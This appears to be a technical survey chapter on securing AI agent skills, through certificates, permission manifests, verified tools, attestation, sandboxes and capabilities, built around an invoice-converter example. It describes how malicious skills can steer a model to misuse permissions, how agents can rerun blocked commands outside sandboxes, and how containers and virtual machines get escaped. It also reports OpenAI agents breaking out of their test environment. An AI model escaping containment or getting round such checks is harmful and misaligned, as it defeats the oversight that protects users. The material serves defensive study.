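Some researchers want to use proofs for much more than plug-ins. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people should build powerful AI systems that provably meet human requirements, with AI doing much of the proving. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, divides such a guarantee into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

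*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) objects mainly to the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete symbolic rules for a prover to work from, and even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. A proof that a DNA-printing machine never makes anything dangerous would need a formula that predicts what any DNA sequence does inside a human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic compared such a demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

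Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expected far more capable attackers within a decade, which would make strong guarantees more necessary, and AI systems much better at mathematics, which would make those guarantees easier to produce. Language models have since made many software proofs much less work, so he was partly right. Dickson's argument is still stronger for the physical world, because easier proofs don't provide the missing rules of biology, and a limit on the probability of harm is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it.

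That part of the dispute hardly affects an invoice converter's file policy. The operating system defines files and network connections, so a consumer can describe them exactly, and "every possible input" means every sequence of bytes, as in the Binder proof. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to develop verified software, but he objects to treating it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

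Dickson's objection applies to third-party code when the policy reaches beyond the computer. If the owner wants a proof that the right supplier gets paid, someone also has to describe banks and people who send false invoices. Speculative execution shows that even a processor can have physical effects that its formal description leaves out, although engineers can study those effects and keep secrets in a separate process. The written instructions in an agent skill are harder to handle, because their effects depend on how a language model responds, and nobody has a set of rules from which to prove how it will respond.

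## Certificates for agent skills, single actions and remote computations

A certificate can support claims about a program, an action or a computation. These claims are narrower than a proof of how a language model will respond to a skill's instructions, which nobody can provide. A program certificate covers every run of the program, as in proof-carrying code. An action certificate covers one call an agent is about to make. A computation certificate links an output to the program and input that produced it, which matters most when the program ran on someone else's computer.

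None of these certificates implies the others. Suppose the invoice converter has produced a spreadsheet and the agent is about to pay a supplier €2,500:

| Certificate | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program | On every input, the converter reads and writes only in the folders its policy allows | The agent may be paying the wrong supplier. If the spreadsheet came from a remote server, the server may have invented it without running the converter. |
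| Action | This payment matches an approved invoice and goes to the account on file | The converter may have read the owner's passwords. The spreadsheet may have come from a different program. |
| Computation | Version 3 of the converter produces this spreadsheet from these forty invoices | Version 3 may also read the owner's passwords. It may change account numbers, so the payment may go to a stranger. |

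### Model-carrying code

R. Sekar and colleagues proposed model-carrying code in 2003 as a less demanding alternative to formal proofs. The producer ships a model, which is a compact description of the requests a program makes to the operating system and the order in which it makes them. The scheme has four steps:

1. The producer runs the program on many inputs, records its requests and uses a tool to turn the recordings into a model.
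2. The consumer's checker searches the model for any sequence of requests that the safety policy forbids.
3. If there is one, the consumer either rejects the program or relaxes the policy.
4. Otherwise the consumer runs the program under a monitor, which stops it if it departs from the model.

The converter's model might let it open a file in /invoices/in, read it, write to a file in /invoices/out, and then either start again or stop. A model like this has a finite number of states, so the search in step 2 always finishes, although no procedure could do the same for every program.

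The consumer doesn't have to trust the model. The search shows that the policy permits everything in the model, and the monitor blocks everything else. If the model is false, the monitor may stop the program early, but the program still can't break the policy.

A monitor could also enforce the policy directly, without a model, but a model lets the owner learn about a conflict before the program runs. If the converter looks up exchange rates online, for example, the owner can decide at installation whether to allow this. The model's main weakness is that test runs may not include rare behaviour, so the monitor might stop a harmless converter the first time it opens a password-protected PDF.

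### Checking scripts against a permission manifest

A permission manifest is simpler than a model. It lists the files, network addresses and other resources that a skill needs, but not the order in which the skill uses them. Comparing a manifest with the owner's policy is easy, but checking that the skill's scripts need nothing beyond what the manifest lists is much harder.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a tool for this called SkillFortify. For each of eight types of resource, including files, the network, the command line and databases, it uses simple rules to infer which access level a skill needs: none, read, write or admin. For example, a web address in the skill means at least "read" for the network, and a request that sends data means at least "write". The tool reports a violation if any inferred level is higher than the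 level in the manifest.

The accompanying confinement theorem states that if the tool reports no violations, no operation in the skill exceeds the skill's manifest. The proof follows the structure of the code. The rules cover each single operation. A choice between two branches requires at most the higher of their two levels, and a loop requires no higher level than its body.

The converter's manifest would contain "write" for files, which includes reading, and "none" for everything else. The check would treat four versions of the converter like this:

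| What the converter does | Result |
|---|---|
| Converts invoices as promised | Passes |
| Also sends each invoice to a web address written in the script | Fails, because it needs the network |
| Also copies the owner's password file into the output folder | Passes, because the levels don't distinguish between folders |
| Also assembles an upload command from fragments of text while running | Can pass, because the tool may not recognise the command |

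The last version doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers only the operations that the tool extracts from the skill. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the tool doesn't follow the flow of a program, so a command that is created only when the program runs is out of scope. A sandbox that checked every action against the manifest could catch such a command. Bhardwaj specifies such a sandbox and states what it would guarantee, but has not built it.

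Bhardwaj tested the analyser on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills. It caught 250 of the malicious ones (92.6 per cent) and raised no false alarms, taking about half a millisecond per skill. But these results provide little evidence for the theorem, because a list of known dangerous patterns was enough to catch all 250. A program had also generated the skills, and the harmless ones contained nothing suspicious. Bhardwaj expects real skills to be a harder test, because they often run commands and use the network for good reasons. Eight of the 20 missed skills used the name of a company's private package to trick an installer. No analysis of the skill alone could detect this, since it depends on which names the company uses.

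### Scripts, instructions and the model between them

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes a more precise analysis that tracks which files and addresses a script can reach. If a script opens a file for writing, the analysis records a pattern that covers every path the file could have. It would reject the converter that copies passwords, because the password file isn't in /invoices/in. If a script runs text as code or starts a program that hasn't been analysed, the analysis treats the script as able to do anything. A harmless converter that starts a separate program to read scanned invoices would therefore fail until someone analysed that program too.

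Metere's example is a skill that downloads and summarises web pages. Its manifest lets it connect to one group of websites and read a cache folder, but the analysis finds that the script also writes to that folder. The write is harmless, and the owner can add the permission or change the script. Honest manifests probably often go out of date this way as scripts change.

A skill's written instructions need different treatment, because they act through the language model. Metere assumes that the model might request anything. Every request must pass through a gate that accepts it only if the manifest includes the permission it needs. By Metere's containment theorem, no session goes beyond the manifest if the analysis covers everything the scripts do and the gate covers everything the model requests. This holds even if an attacker fully controls the model's requests.

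But the instructions can still direct the model to misuse a permission. They could tell it to replace a supplier's account number in the spreadsheet, which only requires writing to the output folder. They could also make it reveal confidential data in an ordinary message to the user, which requires no permission. Bhardwaj likewise excludes the instructions from SkillFortify's guarantees, because models may interpret the same text differently.

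Metere's released code is also much weaker than the theorem requires. It searches scripts for text patterns instead of doing the full analysis, so it could miss a call whose name the script assembles while running. A further check is supposed to search every sequence of up to 100 requests for changes that the activity log would miss. The released code tries these sequences one by one, but with three permissions there are 4^100 of them, about 10^60. The example relies on a solver that the released code doesn't include. The code passes its 53 unit tests, but Metere gives no detection rates on real malicious skills.

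These gaps matter because a call that the checks miss could do damage that an approval request might have prevented. The producer ships a bundle of evidence with the skill, and the consumer's system reruns all the checks and compares the results. If they match, the system stops asking the user to approve irreversible actions that the manifest covers.

### Programs whose types list their permissions

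Another option is to require skills to be written in a language that makes permissions part of a program's type. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon in which agents extend themselves with small programs written in Lean. Each program's type lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or fetching web pages. Every such operation also requires a token, a value that only the system can create and that records which folders or websites it covers. The type checker rejects a converter that tries to open a connection without a network token. The owner can read the list of permissions without reading the program.

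Eisenach and colleagues separate what they have proved from what they trust:

| Claim | Proved in Lean | Trusted or checked another way |
|---|---|---|
| File tools stay in the agent's folders | The text of a path can't lead outside them | The system checks symbolic links as the program runs |
| Programs get only the access their agent has | The system creates no token beyond the agent's permissions | Checks during the build prevent forged tokens |
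| New programs add no access | An accepted program directly names only approved building blocks | Lean's processing of the program, and the code that carries out its requests |

No theorem covers a whole session, and nothing proves that a malicious program can't harm the machine while Lean is loading it. The design is still more convincing than a pattern search because the type checker examines every operation in the program. But producers must write in Lean, and most skills today contain Python or shell scripts. L3M is working software, and its developers have run a first comparison with Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

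### Checking one action at a time

An agent that is about to pay €2,500 can do so safely without a proof about every program it has used, provided this particular payment is correct. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes certificates for single actions. Each type of action has a precondition, which must be true beforehand, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. For a payment, the precondition could have three parts:

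- the amount equals the total of an approved invoice;
- the account is the one on file for that supplier;
- nobody has paid the invoice before.

The postcondition could be that the firm's accounts contain exactly one new payment, for that amount. The language model proposes the payment, and a small program outside the model checks the precondition. If the check succeeds, the program makes the payment, checks the postcondition and issues a certificate in Lean. The certificate records the situation before and after the payment, with proofs that both conditions held. For a series of actions, the situation after each one must match the situation before the next.

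Only the precondition can prevent a bad payment, because the postcondition can only be checked after the money has gone. The proof is also about a record of the situation, which can become outdated. If another program replaces the supplier's account number between the check and the payment, the payment may be wrong even though the check was valid.

Koomullil tested the preconditions on file operations. An agent using GPT-5 worked on five tasks with nine tools, such as those for moving and deleting files. GPT-5 ignored nearly all the malicious instructions in a preliminary trial, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions into the sequence of proposed actions. The precondition checks blocked 12 of them (67 per cent), while a list of forbidden command patterns blocked five (28 per cent).

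This was well short of the 95 per cent target Koomullil had set in advance, but none of the misses came from an error in the checking. Five were deletions in a task whose policy allowed up to five deletions, and the checks blocked the sixth. The other was an attempt to move a recent file, and the policy had no rule about the age of files being moved. The checks blocked none of the six harmless actions that changed or deleted files, but six is too few to estimate how often the checks would block harmless actions.

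### Working on a branch

Some actions can stay provisional until the consumer has checked their results. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) applies this idea to company databases. Its title echoes Necula and Lee's 1998 paper, but the untrusted agent is now a language model instead of a program that moves between computers.

In their prototype, agents repair data pipelines, which are programs that collect and transform data. An agent works on a branch, a separate version of the data, so its changes don't affect the version the company uses. The platform runs correctness checks on the branch and merges the changes only if they pass. For the converter, the checks could confirm that every invoice appears exactly once and that no total is missing. The company can discard failed attempts, so the agent can be wrong several times without doing damage.

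A branch therefore solves the problem with postconditions, because the consumer can check the result before it takes effect. But the checks are ordinary data tests, so they catch only errors someone thought to look for. Tagliabue and Greco present a proof of concept on one commercial platform, Bauplan.

L3M similarly saves a file's old contents before each change. Eisenach and colleagues proved that it can restore them exactly, assuming that the storage system returns the data it was given. By default, L3M sends an action for review only if the action can't be undone and no token limits its reach. A bank payment has no branch and often can't be undone, so a precondition still protects it better.

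### Certificates for an answer

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes certificates for an AI system's answers. An authority publishes a rule that a computer can check, and the system supplies its answer along with a proof that the answer follows the rule. For a tax return, the proof would show that the amount due follows from the signed documents under the published tax rules.

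Before acting on the answer, the user adds a cryptographic commitment to a permanent log. The commitment hides the question, rule, answer, proof and time, but prevents anyone from changing them later. The user discloses the proof only if an auditor asks. Avni and colleagues wrote working examples for tax, self-driving cars and recommendations. They don't try to establish that the documents are genuine or that the rule is right, so a tax return based on a false invoice can still have a valid proof.

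### Turning a computation into algebra

If a converter runs on its publisher's server, the agent may also want evidence that the server ran the advertised program. The agent could rerun the program and compare the results, but then it would have little need for the server. A succinct cryptographic proof is a short piece of evidence that the agent can check much faster than it could repeat the computation.

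These proofs turn statements into polynomials, expressions built from addition and multiplication. Gabbay gives a translation in which 0 means true and any positive number means false:

| Statement | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| a = b | (a − b)² |
| P and Q | P + Q |
| P or Q | P × Q |

Suppose a payment p must equal the invoice total t and go to an account k that is one of two approved accounts, c or d. The condition becomes (p − t)² + (k − c)² × (k − d)² = 0. If the agent pays €2,500 to either approved account for a €2,500 invoice, the left side is 0 and the payment passes. If it pays €2,600, the first term is 100² = 10,000, so the payment fails.

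A computation becomes a table in which each entry follows from an earlier one. In Gabbay's example, the table shows that 2² = 4:

| Column | Base | Exponent | Result | Column it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | None needed |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Each column must either have exponent 0 and result 1, or depend on a column whose exponent is one lower and have a result equal to the base times that column's result. A table with only the last column fails, even though 2² is 4, because the column it depends on is missing.

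The prover, here the server, first commits to the table so that it can't change the table later. It then reveals the values of the polynomials at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree n can agree at no more than n points, so if there are vastly more points to choose from, a false table will almost certainly fail. The agent can therefore check a long computation without seeing most of it. Some versions also hide private inputs.

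Gabbay's scheme for agent actions is a proposal, but companies such as RISC Zero and Succinct already offer systems that prove an ordinary program ran correctly. The program runs on a simple virtual processor, and a table records every instruction it executes. The proof identifies the program by its hash.

Checking such a proof usually takes milliseconds, but producing it takes far more computation. Estimates from around 2025 put this at roughly ten thousand to a million times the computation needed to run the program, although provers are getting faster. At a factor of 100,000, a converter that runs for two seconds would need more than two days of processor time, which the server could spread across many machines. Producing a proof might be reasonable for a small calculation that controls a large payment, but it would be absurd for forty invoices.

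The agent has to trust the cryptography, the checking program and the rules for the table, but not the server or its hardware. In 2025 RISC Zero disclosed that its rules lacked a necessary constraint on some instructions, so a dishonest server could have proved false results. BCF's proof checker had the same kind of weakness.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation is much cheaper because it relies on the processor instead of a mathematical proof. A typical exchange has four steps:

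1. The agent sends the server a random number, which prevents the server from reusing an old report.
2. The server loads the converter into a protected area of memory, and the processor computes a hash of the code.
3. The processor signs a report with the hash, the random number and a public key that the converter has just generated. The manufacturer vouches for the processor's signing key.
4. The agent checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the converter it expects. It then encrypts the invoices so that only this converter can read them.

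The converter typically runs a few per cent slower than normal, though programs that constantly exchange data with the outside can slow down more. Major cloud companies already offer the necessary processors. Haven, a research system from Microsoft, used the same kind of protection to hide whole applications from the machine's operator.

The report covers what the processor loaded at the start. If the processor loaded a general Python interpreter that then fetched the converter's script, the hash identifies only the interpreter, unless the interpreter also reports the script. The agent must also know which hash to expect. If the build is reproducible, the agent can compute that hash from the published source.

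The agent has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In the TEE.fail attack of October 2025, researchers placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted signing keys that let them forge attestation reports. This is a serious problem for tool servers, because the publisher that the agent doesn't trust may own the machine. An attested server at an independent cloud company is safer, provided the publisher can't physically access it.

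### Faithful runs of harmful programs

Both methods can show that a server ran a particular converter, but neither shows whether that converter is safe. If version 3 is the converter that adds 4 per cent to a friend's invoices, a server that runs it faithfully can still produce a valid cryptographic proof and a valid hardware report as evidence that version 3 outputs €2,600 for a €2,500 invoice.

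This evidence is useful in a dispute because it shows that the fault lies in the converter, not in a later change to the spreadsheet. To avoid the overpayment, the agent would need a precondition that compares the payment with the original invoice. An agent that can download the converter doesn't need a computation certificate if it runs the program on its own machine, but it then has to control what the program can access.

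## Isolating a running program: processes, containers and virtual machines

A sandbox limits what a running program can reach, whatever the program tries to do. The consumer needs no proof, certificate or source code, and the program can be any size. The guarantee depends on the software that enforces these limits, and sandboxes differ mainly in how much of that software a hostile program can attack.

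Suppose a malicious version of the invoice converter tries to open /home/ana/passwords.txt. A program can't read the disk directly, so it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. It puts the number for "open a file" in one register and the address of the file's name in another, then executes an instruction that switches the processor into the kernel. The kernel finds the file and checks whether the account the program runs under may read it. The agent started the converter under Ana's account, which may read the file, so the kernel opens it.

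### System-call filters and Landlock

On Linux, a process can give up access before it runs untrusted code. One way is seccomp, a filter that the kernel applies to each system call before carrying it out. The filter can check the call's number and argument values, but it can't read the memory that an argument points to. When a program opens a file, it passes the address of the file's name, so seccomp can ban opening files altogether but can't allow one folder and forbid another. Even if the filter could read the name, another thread in the program could change it between the check and the kernel's use of it.

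Landlock, which Linux added in 2021, fills this gap. The process gives the kernel a list of folders and the access to keep for each. When the converter tries to open the password file, the kernel follows the path and any symbolic links to the actual file, then checks whether a listed folder contains it. None does, so the kernel returns an error. The process can add restrictions later but can't remove any, and every program it starts inherits them. None of this requires administrator rights.

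Landlock doesn't cover every operation. For example, a program can still find out whether a file exists, and files opened before the rules took effect stay open. Sandboxes therefore usually combine Landlock with a seccomp filter that blocks dangerous system calls.

### Sandlock

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a sandbox of this kind for agents that run many short commands. Sandlock turns any rule that it can settle in advance into a Landlock or seccomp rule. For decisions that depend on what the program does, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox. A run of the converter would go like this:

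1. Sandlock creates a new process, which applies the rules to itself and waits until the supervisor is ready.
2. The new process starts the converter.
3. The converter asks for the password file, and the kernel refuses without involving the supervisor.
4. The converter changes a file in the output folder. The supervisor can redirect the change to a separate copy.
5. When the converter finishes, the owner keeps the changes or discards them.

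The supervisor has to avoid the same race, in which a program changes a request's arguments after the supervisor has checked them. For a network connection, it copies the destination once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. When the converter asks to start another program, the supervisor can first freeze every thread that might alter the request. It refuses the request if it can't freeze them.

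Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time on a laptop processor. The Redis database handled 75,200 writes a second inside the sandbox and 75,500 outside it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Network messages that pass through the supervisor take 55 millionths of a second for a round trip instead of 20, but the added delay hardly matters for a language model call that takes seconds.

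Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file and an allowed one, and all ten gave the right result. These were ordinary requests, so they don't show how well Sandlock would resist an expert attack. Wang works for the company that publishes Sandlock. The guarantee holds only if the kernel has no exploitable flaws, and the developers recommend using a small virtual machine when hostile strangers share a computer.

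### Containers

The kernel gives a program in a container its own folder tree and its own lists of processes and network devices, and can limit its memory and processor time. When the converter tries to open /home/ana/passwords.txt, the kernel looks for that name in the container's tree. Docker, the best-known container system, has put only a small Linux installation and the two invoice folders there, so the kernel reports that the file doesn't exist.

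The host's kernel still handles every request from a container. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) points out that a single kernel flaw can therefore allow an escape. A flaw in the container runtime, the program that sets up the container, can also allow one. Users can also undo the protection by sharing too many folders with the container or by letting it control Docker itself.

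### gVisor

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel between the program and the host's kernel. This second kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go that handles more than 200 Linux system calls itself. gVisor intercepts the converter's request before the host's kernel carries it out, and the Sentry looks for the password file in the container's folder tree. It finds nothing and returns an error. If the converter asks for an invoice, gVisor opens the real file through the host's kernel, but the Sentry's own seccomp filter permits only a few dozen types of system call.

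To escape, a hostile program would normally need one flaw that lets it take over the Sentry and another in the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can still reach. But the extra layer slows programs down. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin found in 2019 that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long under gVisor, and that opening a file could take 216 times as long. Google has since made opening files faster, so the second figure is out of date. Programs that make many system calls, such as package installers, still slow down the most.

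### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and the processor keeps the machine's memory separate from the host's. The converter's request to open the password file goes to the guest kernel, which searches a virtual disk. The file isn't on that disk, so the guest kernel can't open it. The host receives only requests to read or write numbered blocks of the disk and never handles the file name. The agent has to copy the invoices onto the disk beforehand and copy the spreadsheet out afterwards. Amazon built Firecracker to start small virtual machines quickly for its cloud customers.

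If the converter takes over the guest kernel, it controls a machine that contains only the invoices. To get further, it must exploit a flaw in Firecracker, in the processor, or in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. In 2020, Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust, while QEMU, a general-purpose alternative, had more than 1.4 million lines. Firecracker is smaller mostly because it imitates only a few simple devices.

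### Trusted code and costs

The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng, who measured Sandlock and Docker themselves but don't explain how they got the figures for gVisor and Firecracker.

| Isolation | What must fail for the converter to get out | Trusted code besides the host's kernel | Start-up | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | The host's kernel or the supervisor | About 7,000 lines of Rust | 6 ms | Close to none for most work |
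| Docker container | The host's kernel or the container runtime | The runtime | About 300 ms | Redis ran at 76 per cent of its normal speed |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then the host's kernel | The Sentry | About 200 ms | High for programs that make many system calls |
| Firecracker | Firecracker, KVM or the processor | About 50,000 lines of Rust | About 100 ms | Small for calculations, larger for disk access, plus memory for a second kernel |

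The host's kernel is part of the trusted computing base in every row. Linux has about 40 million lines of source code, though most of them are drivers for hardware that a given machine doesn't have. gVisor and Firecracker greatly reduce how much of this code a hostile program can reach, though they don't reduce the amount of code itself.

A delay of 300 milliseconds doesn't matter for a converter that runs once a day, but an agent that runs 60 commands a minute, each in a new container, would wait for 18 seconds of every minute. It could keep one container open for the whole session, but then a malicious command could tamper with the files that later commands use.

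### How often isolation fails

Google pays researchers for working attacks on the Linux kernel that break out of a container-like sandbox. By June 2023 it had received 42, and 60 per cent of them used io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing. A seccomp filter that bans the io_uring system calls would have blocked all of those, which is a good argument for using filters even inside a container.

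Flaws in container runtimes are less frequent. In 2019, 2021 and 2024, the developers of runc, the runtime that Docker uses, disclosed flaws that allowed escapes, and they disclosed three more in November 2025. Publicly known escapes from virtual machines are rarer still, but in March 2025 VMware's owner fixed three flaws that attackers were already using.

Past counts of such flaws may not predict future counts well, because language models now find these flaws too, as they did in Wasmtime. Prasakis notes that OpenAI's agents exploited a chain of flaws to escape their test environment before the Hugging Face attack.

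### What coding agents do by default

Coding agents have different defaults. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes*, Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* and an announcement by the code editor company Zed.

| Agent | Default | Exceptions and ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No sandbox | If the user turns it on, it covers shell commands but not file tools, local tool servers or hooks (commands that run at set moments) |
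| Codex | Commands can write only in the current workspace and can't use the network | The agent asks the user for more access |
| Cursor | Shell commands run in a sandbox when possible | A second model reviews commands that need more access |
| Gemini CLI | No sandbox around the whole program | The user can choose one of several kinds, including gVisor |
| Zed | Commands can't write outside the project or use the network | The agent asks the user for temporary access |

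Most of these sandboxes restrict an ordinary process. On a Mac they use Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and on Linux most use Bubblewrap, which creates a container-like environment without administrator rights. Cursor rejected virtual machines on Macs because they started too slowly and used too much memory (Haugland, 2026, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*).

Even an active sandbox may not enforce the converter's policy. Cursor lets sandboxed commands read files outside the workspace by default, so the malicious converter could read Ana's passwords. Cursor added a stricter setting in October 2026. Claude Code has a similar setting that blocks reads from the home folder. If its sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without one unless the user has configured it to stop.

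The agent can also ask to run a failed command again outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, if a rule already allows the command, this second attempt runs without asking the user. Git, which tracks changes to code, can run scripts from a project's .git folder, so a sandboxed program that altered one could have its own code run outside the sandbox later. To prevent this, Codex and Zed forbid writing to that folder, and Cursor protects the scripts in it.

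### SideKernel and its survey

Prasakis asked 80 people about their use of coding agents in an informal online survey. He recruited them through his professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and groups at Georgia Tech. Of the 68 who used agents, 26 (38.2 per cent) ran them in a sandbox, 7 had done so but stopped, and 35 never had. Among those 35, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

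A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandbox use to be lower among agent users in general. But seven of those who had "never" used a sandbox also said that the one built into their agent was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, the share using a sandbox would rise to 48.5 per cent. Some of them may have wrongly assumed it was on, since 59 of the 68 agent users used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default. Haugland gives a figure for requests instead of users. A third of Cursor requests on supported systems ran in a sandbox in February 2026, three months before Cursor made its current mode the recommended default.

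The 33 current and former sandbox users most often complained about having to set up their tools again, getting network connections to work, and sharing files. Prasakis built SideKernel to make these easier on a Mac. SideKernel starts a small virtual machine with a Linux kernel and gives it access to the folder where the user started SideKernel. The guest kernel passes requests for files in that folder to the Mac, which opens the real files. If the agent needs a file outside the folder, it asks with a special command, and the user approves the request on the Mac.

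Sharing a folder is more convenient than copying files to a virtual disk, but the host's file-sharing code then handles requests from the hostile program, so the isolation depends on that code working correctly. The converter can also change or delete anything in the shared folder, so a user who starts SideKernel in the home folder gets little protection for the files there.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products on 23 tests that checked for conveniences, such as being able to paste an image into the agent. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. He wrote both SideKernel and the tests, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. There are known escapes from other virtual machines, so Docker goes too far when it advertises that its sandboxes, which are also small virtual machines, leave "no path back to the host".

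### Proving the isolating layer correct: seL4

The consumer can also rely on a proof about the sandbox instead of the program inside it. One proof covers every program the sandbox will ever run. The verified seL4 kernel is the best-known example.

seL4 has no system call for opening files. It manages only basic things such as memory, threads and messages, and a file server runs as an ordinary program on top of it. To ask for a file, the converter sends the server a message, which it can do only if it holds a capability for that purpose. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that names an object and lists what its holder may do with it. A program can't forge one. The converter could hold one capability for reading invoices and none that leads to the passwords.

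The main isolation proofs establish two properties:

- **Integrity.** Let W(c) be the set of objects that component c's capabilities allow it to affect. If a step by c takes the system from state s to state s′, every object outside W(c) is the same in s and s′.
- **Confidentiality.** If two starting states differ only in data that c has no permission to learn, c observes the same things in both.

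Both properties hold for any code that c runs, provided the capabilities have been distributed correctly. The proofs also assume that the processor behaves as described and that the start-up code is correct. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so c might still learn a secret through a timing side channel. The proofs vary by processor type, and the main ones cover a kernel on a single core. They don't cover the file server, so a bug in it could still expose the passwords.

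seL4 has withstood at least one serious test. In a project for the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers put it on the computer of an unmanned helicopter, with Linux running in a virtual machine for less critical tasks. Professional attackers who already controlled that Linux system could crash it but couldn't reach the rest of the computer. An agent's compilers and package installers also expect Linux, so they would have to run in such a virtual machine too. The proof would then cover the barrier between virtual machines, but not the Linux inside or all the software that imitates its devices.

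### CHERI's checked pointers

All the methods so far separate whole processes or machines, but CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, can separate components inside one process. It replaces ordinary pointers, which hold only an address, with 128-bit pointers that also hold the limits of a memory region and a list of permissions. A hidden extra bit, the tag, marks each pointer as genuine.

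Suppose the host gives the converter's PDF library a read-only pointer to a 4,096-byte invoice. The processor checks every use of the pointer. Bytes are numbered from 0, so reading byte 4,096, one past the end, causes an error, as does any attempt to write. The library can make a pointer to part of the invoice but not to a larger region. If it overwrites part of a pointer with an ordinary number, the tag disappears and the pointer no longer works. The library therefore can't reach passwords elsewhere in the process unless it receives a pointer that leads to them.

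If the host blocks direct system calls, the library has to call a function in the host to open a file. The host supplies a sealed pointer, which the library can use to make the call but can't read or alter. The function then applies the file policy. CHERI can also set bounds on each array, whereas WebAssembly protects a module's memory only as a whole.

The library can escape only if the processor has a flaw, the code that sets up the pointers contains a mistake, or the host passes a pointer that covers too much memory. Researchers have proved that, in a formal description of Arm's experimental Morello processor, no sequence of ordinary instructions can give a component more access than it started with. The proof doesn't cover the physical chip or leaks through speculative execution. Larger pointers take more memory, and developers have to recompile their programs and sometimes change them.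 Ordinary laptops and servers don't have CHERI processors yet, so few agents could use this protection today.

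## Permissions, secrets and network access inside a sandbox

Isolation holds a program to the permissions its owner grants, even if those permissions let it do harm. Suppose Ana runs the invoice converter in a virtual machine that no program can break out of. If she gives the converter an internet connection and the firm's bank login, it can pay a stranger without attacking the virtual machine.

### Least privilege for the converter

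Under least privilege, Ana starts from nothing and adds a permission only if the task needs it. Her policy already covers files, connections, other programs and time. A full set of permissions also has to cover secrets and memory:

| Resource | Permission | What a wider one would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Read files in /invoices/in | Altering the originals, so that nobody could check the spreadsheet against them |
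| Spreadsheet | Create and change files in /invoices/out | Changing files that run when Ana next logs in |
| Network | None | Sending the invoices to anyone |
| Other programs | None | Getting a program with more access to do the sending |
| Secrets | None | Using the agent's accounts |
| Time and memory | 60 seconds, 1 gigabyte | Tying up the computer |

Developers often keep access keys in environment variables, which are named settings. On Linux and macOS, a new program normally receives a copy of its parent's environment variables, so a converter confined to two folders could get the agent's keys without opening a file. The agent should start the converter with an empty environment.

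### Access lists and capabilities

Operating systems record permissions in two main ways. One is the access control list, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines as a list of those who may use an object, such as a file. The other is the capability, the unforgeable token that seL4 uses.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities differ in how programs use them. With access lists, a program gives the name of a file, and the system separately checks whether the program's account may open it. A capability both identifies a file and grants the right to use it, so a program can't refer to a file that it has no right to use. The two can look equivalent in a table with a row for each program and a column for each file, where an access list stores a column and a set of capabilities stores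 a row, because the table leaves out this difference.

Access lists also tend to be coarse. In practice they name user accounts, which rarely change, and every program Ana starts normally runs under her account. Capability systems can give each running program its own set of capabilities. On an ordinary Linux host, the agent can imitate this by opening the forty invoices itself and passing the open files to the converter, which then needs no permission to open anything.

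An agent can take back a capability if it grants access through a forwarder, a small object that passes requests on to the real object. The agent gives the converter a capability for the forwarder and switches the forwarder off when the run ends. Miller and colleagues give this answer to the common objection that capabilities can't be taken back.

### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its legitimate permissions on behalf of a user who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler wrote debugging output to any file the user named. The engineers also gave it permission to write to a system folder so that it could collect statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system allowed the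 write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

Hardy found no simple fix. Making the compiler refuse every file in that folder would also block users with a right to write there, while refusing only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The engineers added a way for the compiler to state whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. With capabilities, the user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write to it.

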